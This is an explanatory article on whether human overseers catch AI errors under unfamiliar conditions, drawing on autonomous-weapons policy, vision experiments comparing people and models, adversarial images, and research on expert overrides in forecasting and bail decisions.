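# Human overseers as a safeguard when AI meets unfamiliar conditions

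## Stating what the human overseer is supposed to catch

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can approve, reject, correct or take over from an automated system. Pilots, plant operators and factory supervisors oversaw automated systems long before AI, and researchers have studied such oversight for decades. It has become more pressing because engineers now build AI by fitting a model to a large collection of examples instead of writing rules. The model can match a specialist on cases that resemble those examples, but it can fail badly on others, often with no outward sign that anything has changed. The usual response is to keep a person in charge, who is expected to notice the mistake and step in.

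### The claim and who relies on it

In its strong form, the claim is that a competent person at the point of decision will catch many of the errors that unfamiliar conditions cause. The reasoning is that nobody can test a system on every situation it will meet, and a learned model is most likely to go wrong in the situations that testing missed. People have a general understanding of the task and do not need to have seen a nearly identical case before, so they tend to make mistakes on different cases. On this view, someone who does worse than the model on ordinary cases, and even overall, can still be a good safeguard if they are right often enough when the model is wrong.

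The part about testing is better supported. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to be flexible. No one can therefore list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance, and somebody has to judge while the agent is running. The paper also argues that reviewing an agent's outputs does not reliably catch its errors, which already weakens the reassurance somewhat. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, argued that models tend to err on data unlike their training data, while people can be quite good at recognising such data from context. He cited early evidence that people predict fairly well which common objects an image model will get wrong, and added that AI advice can mislead experts.

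In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. In close ground combat, he argues, a child crouched by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers infer which from behaviour and context in a way that a model matching pixels to learned patterns cannot. His own experience complicates this argument. In 2009, after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, he authorised fire that wounded two of his own Rangers. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in the evidence might have helped, but still wants a person to make the call. His case therefore depends on people being right where the machine is wrong, which is narrower than being reliable in chaos and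 harder to observe.

Much of the international debate on autonomous weapons centers on the phrase "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes this as the type and degree of control that preserves human agency. That leaves much open, and Roff and Moyes (2021) acknowledge that "meaningful" mainly stands for a concept that states have yet to define together. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left this standard vague on purpose because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

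A group of governmental experts (GGE) at the United Nations works on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's running draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), states that such weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) welcomes that requirement in a later draft, along with others on predictability and reliability. No treaty includes these requirements yet. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), in November 2026 the convention's member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding one, and the ICRC again urged a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

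Regulators of civilian AI rely on the same idea. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a critical and "perhaps final" safeguard, and they read Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring it for the risks that remain after technical measures. AI developers depend on it too. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) observes that the oversight of AI training "bottoms out in human judgement".

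### In, on and out of the loop

How much a person can catch depends on when they can intervene. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes once the system is running. Just Security matches human-in-the-loop weapons roughly to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category and human-on-the-loop weapons to its "operator-supervised" one. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cautions that these labels are not universally agreed legal classifications.

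The same machine can also be described as having an operator on the loop or in the loop. The defence company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop.

What an overseer must catch depends on their position. A person in the loop has to catch errors before approving them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this arrangement the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume of decisions rises. A person on the loop has to notice an error and step in, so inattention alone is enough to let it through. A person out of the loop exercises judgement only before launch, and would have to foresee the unfamiliar case instead of recognising it. An ICRC position paper (March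 2026) describes this difficulty for autonomous weapons, where the user cannot determine in advance who or what an activated weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

### What makes a situation unfamiliar

Developers of a vehicle recogniser for a drone might train a model on summer photographs of vehicles in open country, each labelled "enemy tank" or "other". The range and mix of cases in those photographs is the model's training distribution. If an army then flies the drone over snow in January, the difference between the cases the model learned from and those it now has to classify is a distribution shift. A white-painted tank half buried in a snowdrift is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it is unlike anything in the training photographs. A new photograph of a tank in a July wheatfield is in-distribution, even though the model never saw that picture.

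The model can fail in the snow because its training did not force it to rely on the turret and the gun. If most of the tanks stood on churned brown earth, the model could use the earth as a clue. In a textbook case that Groh gives, a model that has seen cows on grass and camels on sand may label a cow on a beach a camel. Shifts can also be far subtler than snow. Groh describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy still dropped by 3% to 15% across dozens of models, yet a person looking over the new images would have seen no obvious change in content to explain the loss.

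Statisticians separate three kinds of shift. Write *x* for the input (the image) and *y* for the right answer.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes while the relation between an input and its right answer, P(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Snow is an example, since a tank under snow is still a tank. Human overseers are best suited to catching this kind of shift because the unfamiliar feature is visible in the image.

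In a prior probability shift, the class frequencies P(*y*) change, while the appearance of each class, P(*x*|*y*), stays the same. (Groh's printed formula holds P(*y*|*x*) constant here, but the usual definition holds P(*x*|*y*) constant, and P(*y*|*x*) then has to change.) Suppose that half the vehicles in the summer photographs were enemy tanks, and that a certain blurred outline appears three times as often with those tanks as with other vehicles. Given that outline, "enemy tank" is right 75% of the time. On a winter supply road where one vehicle in twenty is an enemy tank, the odds that the same outline is an enemy tank are 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. A model that still reports 75% will call in strikes on trucks. An operator who sees one image at a time has no reason to object, because every image looks normal, but someone who knows what traffic uses the road might.

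Concept drift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), the relation between inputs and labels. Suppose an allied unit captures a column of enemy tanks and drives them home. The images still match the training photographs, but the label "enemy tank" is now wrong, and only a person who has heard about the capture can know that. Psychologists call this a broken-leg case, in which the model doesn't take into account a rare, decisive fact. Groh notes that most real shifts mix all of these kinds of shift.

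### What a successful catch requires

To catch an error, the overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, work out the right answer, have the authority to act on that judgement, and act in time. Gaube and colleagues' definition of intervention covers much of this, since it presupposes that the person understands enough to recognise that action is needed and has the control to carry it out. Formal authority is not enough. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, overseers must also know that they may override, and overriding must not harm their careers where managers measure throughput.

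*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that the case people have in mind is Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 this Soviet officer saw a computerised warning system report an American missile launch. He correctly judged the report false, was in a position to hold it back from his superiors, and did so while it still mattered. Keating contrasts this with an incident that CNN reported in September 2026, in which an intelligence analyst using AI misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to board the ship. Somebody discovered the error, but by then, CNN's sources said, military planes were in the air. Neither how the analyst used AI nor how the error came to light is public, so the incident shows only that a person at the first stage passed the error on and that the correction came very late.

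Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine introduced in 1982, could have refused to continue when it halted, but they did not stop to judge whether it was safe. The machine halted often, with error messages that explained little, and operators learned to press a key and proceed, dozens or hundreds of times a day. By the time a halt meant real danger, they had stopped treating halts as warnings. Six patients received overdoses and three of them died. Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US Digital Service, retells the story in Military Times as an argument against relying on a human in the loop.

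An overseer corrects an error only if all four requirements are met, so their success rates multiply. Suppose the overseer notices 80% of a model's errors, judges 80% of those correctly, is free to act on 80% of those, and is quick enough in 80% of the remaining cases. The overseer then corrects 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the errors, so more than half get through even though each step usually succeeds.

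### When oversight improves accuracy

That share is the correction rate, *c*: the proportion of the model's wrong outputs that the overseer puts right. Its counterpart is the false override rate, *f*: the proportion of the model's correct outputs that the overseer wrongly changes. Let *e* be the model's error rate. Alone, the model is right in a share 1 − *e* of cases. The overseer turns *e*·*c* of all cases from wrong to right and (1 − *e*)·*f* from right to wrong, so oversight changes accuracy by

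*e*·*c* − (1 − *e*)·*f*.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even condition *c*/*f* = (1 − *e*)/*e*, so an overseer has to be more selective when the model is more accurate. At an error rate of 30%, an overseer breaks even by correcting wrong outputs at 2.3 times the rate at which they spoil correct ones. At 5% the ratio is 19, and at 1% it is 99.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how widely outcomes can vary. In a yes-or-no task where an AI is right in two thirds of cases and a person overrides it in one third, the pair is right every time if every override corrects an error, but only one third of the time if every override replaces a correct answer. The override rate is the same either way, so it does not measure the value of the oversight.

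Researchers therefore measure the two rates separately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. In those cases, "over-reliance" is the fraction of the AI's wrong answers that people switch to, and "under-reliance" is the fraction of its right answers that they decline. These are close to 1 − *c* and *f*. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends scoring responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, alongside overall accuracy. The AI assistants in *Adjust for Trust* were right 71% and 64% of the time, so an overseer needed a *c* of only about 2.4 or 1.8 times *f* to help. A good result at those error rates does not show that an overseer would help with a system that errs once in a hundred cases.

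Now put the vehicle recogniser through the formula, with invented but plausible rates.

| Conditions | *e* | *c* | *f* | Errors put right, per 100 cases | Correct outputs spoiled, per 100 cases | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 5% | 40% | 3% | 2.0 | 2.85 | −0.85 points |
| Snow, overseer unaffected | 30% | 40% | 3% | 12.0 | 2.1 | +9.9 points |
| Snow, overseer also worse | 30% | 15% | 8% | 4.5 | 5.6 | −1.1 points |

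The overseer makes the system slightly worse in summer but, with the same rates, much better in snow. An overseer with these rates helps once the model's error rate exceeds *f*/(*c* + *f*), here 7%. If the overseer reviews every case, about 8% of cases must be snow cases before the gains in snow outweigh the small losses in summer.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but they are seldom equally harmful. If a wrong output is about one and a half times as harmful as a correct one that the overseer spoils, the overseer does more good than harm in summer too. Spoiling a correct output can also be the worse mistake. When the model correctly labels a friendly vehicle "other" and the operator overrides it, the override can kill people.

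The last row of the table differs from the one above it only in the person's performance. The overall correction rate falls to 15% when each of the four links in the chain works about 62% of the time instead of 80%, so no link has to collapse. At those rates, oversight breaks even only when the model is wrong in more than a third of cases. Some decline is to be expected, because the operator looks through the same camera at the same drifted-over hull and may also have learned the job in summer. The claim therefore depends on whether people hold up under the same shift that defeats the model, and measuring the model's error rate, however carefully, cannot settle that.

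## Finding out whether people see correctly where models fail

The snow example did not show whether an overseer sees better than the model in conditions where the model fails. Vision scientists have tested this by giving people and models the same altered pictures. Nearly all of these pictures show everyday objects, so the results may not hold for battlefield or medical images.

### Distorted photographs

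The early evidence favoured people. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, degraded photographs in twelve ways, including blur, rotation, low contrast and random noise. In each trial a person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and picked one of 16 categories such as dog, chair or truck. The researchers collected 82,880 trials, mostly with five or six people per distortion, and ran three well-known image networks on the same task. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on the other distortions, narrowly for low contrast and by a wider margin for noise, blur and rotation. The networks also failed in odd ways, with one labelling almost every picture "bottle" under heavy noise.

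The same researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind. But a network trained on black and white specks performed at chance on pictures with a different random grain, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person. The researchers contrast this with a person at a carnival parade, who can recognise objects through a shower of confetti without ever having seen one before. Defenders of human oversight have this ability in mind.

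By 2021 the best models had mostly caught up with people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, over 85,120 trials. People still led on five sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best models matched or beat people on the other twelve, which included low contrast, false colour and random noise. The size of the training collection made the biggest difference to how well models did. People seem to do best against models when an image keeps an object's shape but loses its surface detail.

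Part of the models' progress may come from having seen similar distortions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched a collection of hundreds of millions of web images that developers use for training. They easily found blurred and noisy pictures like those in the standard robustness test, so blur is in-distribution for a model trained on that collection. They therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. Nineteen university students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then chose among 16 categories, for 11,400 trials in all. The best models still matched or outperformed the best people.

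The students had more than ten times as long to look at each image as people in the earlier experiments, so haste does not explain that result. But the distortions were drastic. Li and colleagues tuned the strongest level so that either people or a standard model could only guess. The models also differed far more from one another than on older tests, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points against about 10, so results for the best models are a poor guide to any particular one. A vehicle recogniser that an army trains from scratch on a few thousand summer photographs is closer to the networks of 2018, and its overseer may have a real advantage in snow. The overseer can add less if the recogniser is built on a model that has already learned from millions of winter pictures.

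People have a clearer lead over models when objects are seen from unusual viewpoints. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 everyday objects either upright or rotated to odd angles. They asked 24 people to choose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Observer | Accuracy on rotated objects |
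|---|---|
| People, unlimited time (about 2 seconds on average) | 98.9% |
| Best of five conventional vision networks | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.7% |

People made almost no errors when they had unlimited time. When the researchers showed each picture for only 40 or 150 ms, people's accuracy on rotated objects fell towards that of the networks. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures for having fooled another network. On the rest, the best conventional network reached 82% and people were still close to 100%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles text and images, already nearly matched people in 2024, but the other models of that type lost a good deal of accuracy on rotated objects. An overseer's advantage in recognising an overturned truck therefore depends on the model.

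### Whether people and models fail on the same images

Accuracy alone does not show how many errors an overseer could catch. If a person and a model are each right 70% of the time, they may fail on the same 30 images in a hundred, in which case the person corrects nothing, or on largely different ones. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency, written κ (kappa). They count how often two observers agree, meaning that both get an image right or both get it wrong, and compare that with the agreement expected if their errors were unrelated:

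κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For observers who are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, chance agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). κ is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 if their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. κ corrects for chance agreement because two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never fail on the same one.

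When person and model have the same accuracy *p*, the person is right on a share *p*(1 − κ) of the model's errors. At 70% accuracy, that is 70% of the errors if κ is 0 and 35% if κ is 0.5. This share is the most that the overseer's own vision can contribute to the correction rate *c*, because a person who knows the answer may still fail to notice the error or act on it.

In the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that people's errors overlapped much more with other people's than with any model's, averaged over the 17 sets. Most models failed on the same images as one another, even when their designs differed. ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two networks of different design trained on the same photographs, had a κ between 0.56 and 0.74 on five of the sets. If both networks were 70% accurate, a κ of 0.74 would mean that the second was right on only about 18% of the first one's errors. Changing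 the training pictures but not the design usually lowered κ much more, in one case to 0.09. People have learned from very different material, so a person is a better backup than a second network trained on the same data. This difference in errors also supports the idea that an overseer who is less accurate than the model can still catch some of its errors.

How much the errors overlap depends on how hard the images are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the data from the 2021 comparison and placed 65 distortion conditions on a single scale of human difficulty. To score each condition, they transformed people's accuracy to spread out values near 0% and 100%, then divided the drop from undistorted pictures by the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. The scores fell into four bands, called reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. In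 the extreme band people could only guess, so an overseer can't help there by looking at the images, however badly the model does.

In the two middle bands, people's errors agreed with each other's more than with almost any model's. No model's overall agreement with people came close to the human level, though models that learn from pictures and text together came nearest. Convolutional networks, an older design, made fairly human-like errors under mild distortion, but their κ with people fell to nearly zero under heavy blur or noise. People tended to fail on the same images under mild distortion, but their errors varied more from person to person under heavy distortion, so a second human reviewer would add most in the harder conditions. The study had only four participants per condition and tested models from families such as CLIP and BLIP instead of the large systems of 2026, so the exact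 rankings deserve less weight than the general pattern.

Xu and colleagues regard human-like errors as a reason to trust a model, since people can predict and interpret them more easily. But these errors are a problem for a safeguard that depends on a person noticing them. An overseer may understand why a model mistook a snow-covered truck for a tank and still make the same mistake. Better training can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder for a person to catch.

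### Images altered to fool a model

Unlike an image obscured by snow, an adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to fool a classifier. The change can be too slight for a person to notice or care about. A classifier adds up evidence from a very large number of pixel values. If each value shifts slightly in a direction that favours the wrong label, the shifts accumulate, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference. The altered images fooled two networks that had not been used to make them between 57% and 89% of the time. The same pattern, flipped upside down before it was added, changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

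People give far more weight to the main content of the picture. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, suggest that this is because human vision develops in a richer environment than a set of still photographs, serves many purposes besides naming things, and represents objects in three dimensions. They also suggest that the visual cortex's extensive feedback connections, which most image networks lack, play a part.

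Alterations designed to fool networks can also make people less accurate when they see an image only briefly. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people images for about 63 to 71 ms and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. In the cat and dog task, 29 of 35 participants did worse on altered images than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 did worse than on images with the alteration flipped. When the picture matched neither label, people still chose the label the alteration favoured more often than chance. With no time limit, the alterations generally did not change what people reported.

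Veerabadran and colleagues' first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants, so it is probably the same data and not a replication. They report error rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped pattern. In an online version with 50 people and unlimited viewing, the error rate was still 13.5% against 8.9%. The researchers accept that these fairly strong alterations may simply have covered useful parts of the picture.

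Their later experiments avoided this problem by using much weaker alterations and no time limit. In each of three experiments, between 389 and 396 people saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph and chose, for example, the more cat-like one, even when the photograph did not show a cat. They typically chose the version that the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. In one experiment, with the smallest change (two steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255), people chose that version 52% of the time and a neural network chose it 85.3% of the time. This is a measurable bias in choosing between near-identical images, not a mistake about what the picture shows. When people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors.

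An overseer might also catch errors by knowing what tends to fool the model. Zhou and Firestone tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), which reports eight experiments, most with 200 people. Participants saw images that had fooled a network and guessed which label it had given. The first experiment used abstract patterns, and people picked the network's label over a random alternative 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they had to choose from 48 labels, 88% of participants still did better than chance.

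That 88% includes everyone who beat chance by any margin. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant matched the network on about 10% of images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. In the experiment closest to an overseer's task, people looked at handwritten digits that were still readable and guessed which wrong digit the network had reported. They were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Dujmović and colleagues also ran a new test with four labels per image. Agreement was 49.8% when the other three labels were chosen at random, but fell to 28.5% when they shared some visible feature with the image, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People can sometimes see why a network produced a label, but they are poor at predicting the label.

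Patches are a more practical threat to cameras in the field than slight changes to a whole image, because an attacker can print a conspicuous pattern and place it in one part of the scene without access to the computer. Elsayed and colleagues reproduce a patch that causes a classifier to label a picture "toaster" from several viewpoints. One attack that Zhou and Firestone tested changed only about 2% of the pixels, near the border of the picture, and could make a classifier label a subway train a "milk can".

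Researchers have also built patches against detectors, including detectors that look for vehicles in aerial photographs. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a patch can cause a wrong label or prevent a box from being drawn. If a pattern on a bus produces a box labelled "tank", a person who looks at the photograph has a good chance of seeing a bus with a strange panel on its roof. If a pattern on a tank stops the detector from drawing a box, an overseer who reviews only detections never sees the tank, even if they could have recognised it. In photographs taken from high altitude, a vehicle may also cover too few pixels for a person to recognise.

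### What the overseer sees on the screen

People in all these experiments saw the picture itself, but many operators see only a processed version, such as a map symbol, a label with a confidence score, or a tight crop inside a box. Operators who see only a label lose almost all of the human advantage.

Suppose that a system sorts vehicles into "enemy tank" and "other", and that the overseer sees only the label. The overseer cannot tell correct outputs with the same label from incorrect ones, so they override both at the same rate *r*. The correction rate and the false override rate are then equal, and the change in accuracy, *e*·*c* − (1 − *e*)·*f*, becomes

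*r*(2*e* − 1).

When there are two possible answers, an overseer who can't tell which outputs are wrong lowers accuracy by overriding them, unless the model is wrong more than half the time. At the 30% error rate assumed for snow, overriding one output in ten lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points. Showing the overseer a confidence score helps only if the model is usually wrong when its score is low. Scores are least dependable on unfamiliar inputs. The networks in Dujmović and colleagues' study labeled abstract patterns as objects with more than 99% confidence.

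Overseers can still correct the model using knowledge from outside the system. Someone who knows what traffic uses the winter supply road could reject a doubtful "enemy tank" label there without seeing any images, relying on knowledge of the road rather than eyesight.

A box drawn on the full image keeps more of the person's advantage than a crop does, since the overseer can check the label against what is inside the box and around it. A crop cuts out context such as the farmyard that would have shown that the "launcher" was a grain auger. If the console offers only the model's own categories, the overseer may also have to choose a wrong label, as Elsayed and colleagues' participants did when they had to call a picture a cat or a dog and it was neither.

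Some sensors produce images that people cannot read unaided. An infrared camera records heat, so a tank with a warm engine stands out, while one that has stood cold all night can fade into the ground. Imaging radar records reflected radio waves, so a vehicle may appear as a cluster of bright points that changes with the viewing angle, and tall objects can seem to lean towards the radar. These images can be ordinary inputs for a model trained on them, but an untrained person may find them as uninformative as the extreme band on Xu and colleagues' scale, because what counts as OOD depends on the observer. Software can turn the radar return into something readable, such as an outline with a label, but the overseer then cannot use the image to check the software's interpretation independently.

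People therefore have an advantage over a model when they see the raw scene, have time to look at it, and know the objects. The last condition is easy to overlook because the experimenters made sure it was met. Geirhos and colleagues merged the fine-grained classes in their image collection, which include over a hundred breeds of dog, into 16 familiar categories. Elsayed and colleagues did much the same because typical participants might not recognise a Chesapeake Bay retriever. Ollikka and colleagues dropped wrong answers that a non-specialist could not tell from the right one, such as labrador for golden retriever. These experiments left out the kind of distinction an operator must make to tell an enemy tank from a similar model in an ally's army.

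## Choosing overseers whose judgement holds in unfamiliar situations

Experience makes people's judgement reliable only in some kinds of work. An army might look for experienced people to oversee its vehicle recogniser, because telling an enemy tank from a similar allied vehicle takes expertise, but their experience may help least in the conditions where the recogniser fails.

### When experience produces skill

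In 2009, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists from opposing camps, tried to settle when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied how experts such as fire commanders succeed, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learned, and that memory supplies the answer.

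Skill of this kind can develop only where there are valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person could observe and what happens next. The person also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders can become skilled because a building probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse. Long-term political forecasting offers no such cues, and the experts whom Philip Tetlock studied did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a knack for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself.

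Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among photo interpreters, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance among intelligence analysts, court judges and personnel selectors. Identifying vehicles in photographs resembles photo interpretation, but deciding from a vehicle's movements that its driver is a fighter is closer to intelligence analysis, and an operator may be much worse at it. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm among professionals. They allow for skilled judgement in war, which they class with poker as uncertain but rich in valid cues. Lack of feedback may be the bigger problem, since an operator who approves a strike may never learn what the vehicle was.

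A truly new situation can undermine both conditions. The operator has had no practice in it, and cues learned elsewhere may no longer be reliable. For example, someone who learned in summer that a tank without fresh tracks is probably a wreck will misjudge a working tank after a night of snow. The operator's intuition is then out-of-distribution, just as the model is. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters at a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding around the structural supports had unexpected damage. The firefighters had fought many fires but had never had a chance to learn about that kind.

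People have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a guess, and their confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, even when that information is poor. An army therefore can't find good overseers by asking who feels sure. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it. They also suggest that people are better at recognising the limits of their expertise in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as weather forecasting and engineering.

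An army that expects to fight in snow can have its operators practise on winter images and promptly tell them the right answers, but it could also train the model on the same images. The overseer matters most in conditions nobody foresaw, and nobody can arrange practice for those.

### Whether people recognise real exceptions

The hope that people will handle unfamiliar conditions is older than AI. Its best-known form is the broken-leg case, which the psychologist Paul Meehl described in the 1950s. A statistical rule might predict that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule.

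Meehl was nonetheless sceptical of experts. His 1954 book reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical rules. The rules were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the professionals had. Kahneman and Klein cite a larger review from 2000 that covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference.

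Those studies mainly test people against rules, whereas an overseer sees the rule's answer and can change it. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl considered this arrangement in *Science* in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule find too many exceptions, so they make more harmful changes than helpful ones.

Exceptions to a rule should be rare because they need strong evidence. If a rule is right 90% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a fact justifies an override only if it is more than nine times as likely to be present when the rule is wrong as when it is right. Most hunches are weaker evidence than that, although a fact like a broken leg easily meets the condition.

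Companies that forecast demand for their products provide a large body of evidence on real overrides. Software predicts each product's sales for the next week or month, and planners adjust the forecast if they know of something the software has missed, such as a sales promotion. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) compared the software's forecasts and the planners' final forecasts with actual sales at three manufacturers and a retailer. The table gives the average percentage error, excluding the most extreme values.

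| Companies | Planners' change | Error of the software's forecast | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Lowered the forecast | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers | Raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer | Lowered the forecast | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer | Raised the forecast | 32.1% | 64.9% |

Planners helped a lot when they lowered a forecast and did harm when they raised one. Optimism probably explains much of the difference. About a third of the manufacturers' upward changes and half of the retailer's went in the wrong direction, with sales coming in below the software's original forecast. A minority of bad changes caused the damage at the manufacturers, since the median error fell slightly after upward changes too. The retailer's software also left planners plenty of errors to correct, since simply assuming that sales would stay the same was more accurate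 than both the software and the planners.

The three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, so their planners were not saving changes for rare, decisive facts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the research, reports that changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. This is roughly what we would expect from Meehl's example if planners make large changes when they know something important and small ones when they are tinkering.

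Earlier laboratory work, which Fildes and colleagues review, had similar results. People adjusted statistical forecasts even when they had no extra information, partly because they saw patterns in random variation. In one experiment, they kept doing so even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. But when they had reliable information about an event that the statistics left out, their changes tended to improve the forecasts.

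### Which people override well

Research on bail decisions shows how much overseers differ from one another. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in an American city where an algorithm recommends whether to release a defendant before trial and a judge decides. Judges are supposed to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

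A lenient judge will see more misconduct simply because more defendants are free to commit it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The city assigns judges to cases almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for groups of defendants with different risk scores.

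The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better.

The better judges had similar years of experience, demographics and political affiliations to the rest, so choosing by seniority would not have identified them. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on facts that the algorithm did not use, such as mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others put more weight on race and other demographic factors. Court records suggest that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent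 crime, the weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants, although the arrest was almost no evidence about the person in front of them.

Angelova and colleagues also tried a test that other organisations could use to choose overseers. They built a model that imitated the judges' release decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that they were adding useful information, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that they were adding noise. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar result from 1970, in which statistical imitations of 29 clinicians were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because the imitations were consistent.

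Angelova and colleagues can estimate what share of judges are good, but say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, even though the judges had about 610 cases each on average. An army would have far fewer unfamiliar cases on which to judge an operator. The study also does not show that someone who overrides well in ordinary conditions will do so in unfamiliar ones.

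Evidence from child-welfare hotlines is more encouraging. Hotline workers decide which reports of possible harm to investigate, partly based on a computed risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines decisions at a hotline where the software had miscalculated some scores. Workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong. They also chose to investigate around 30% of the cases the software rated lowest risk, which helped them avoid many mistaken dismissals.

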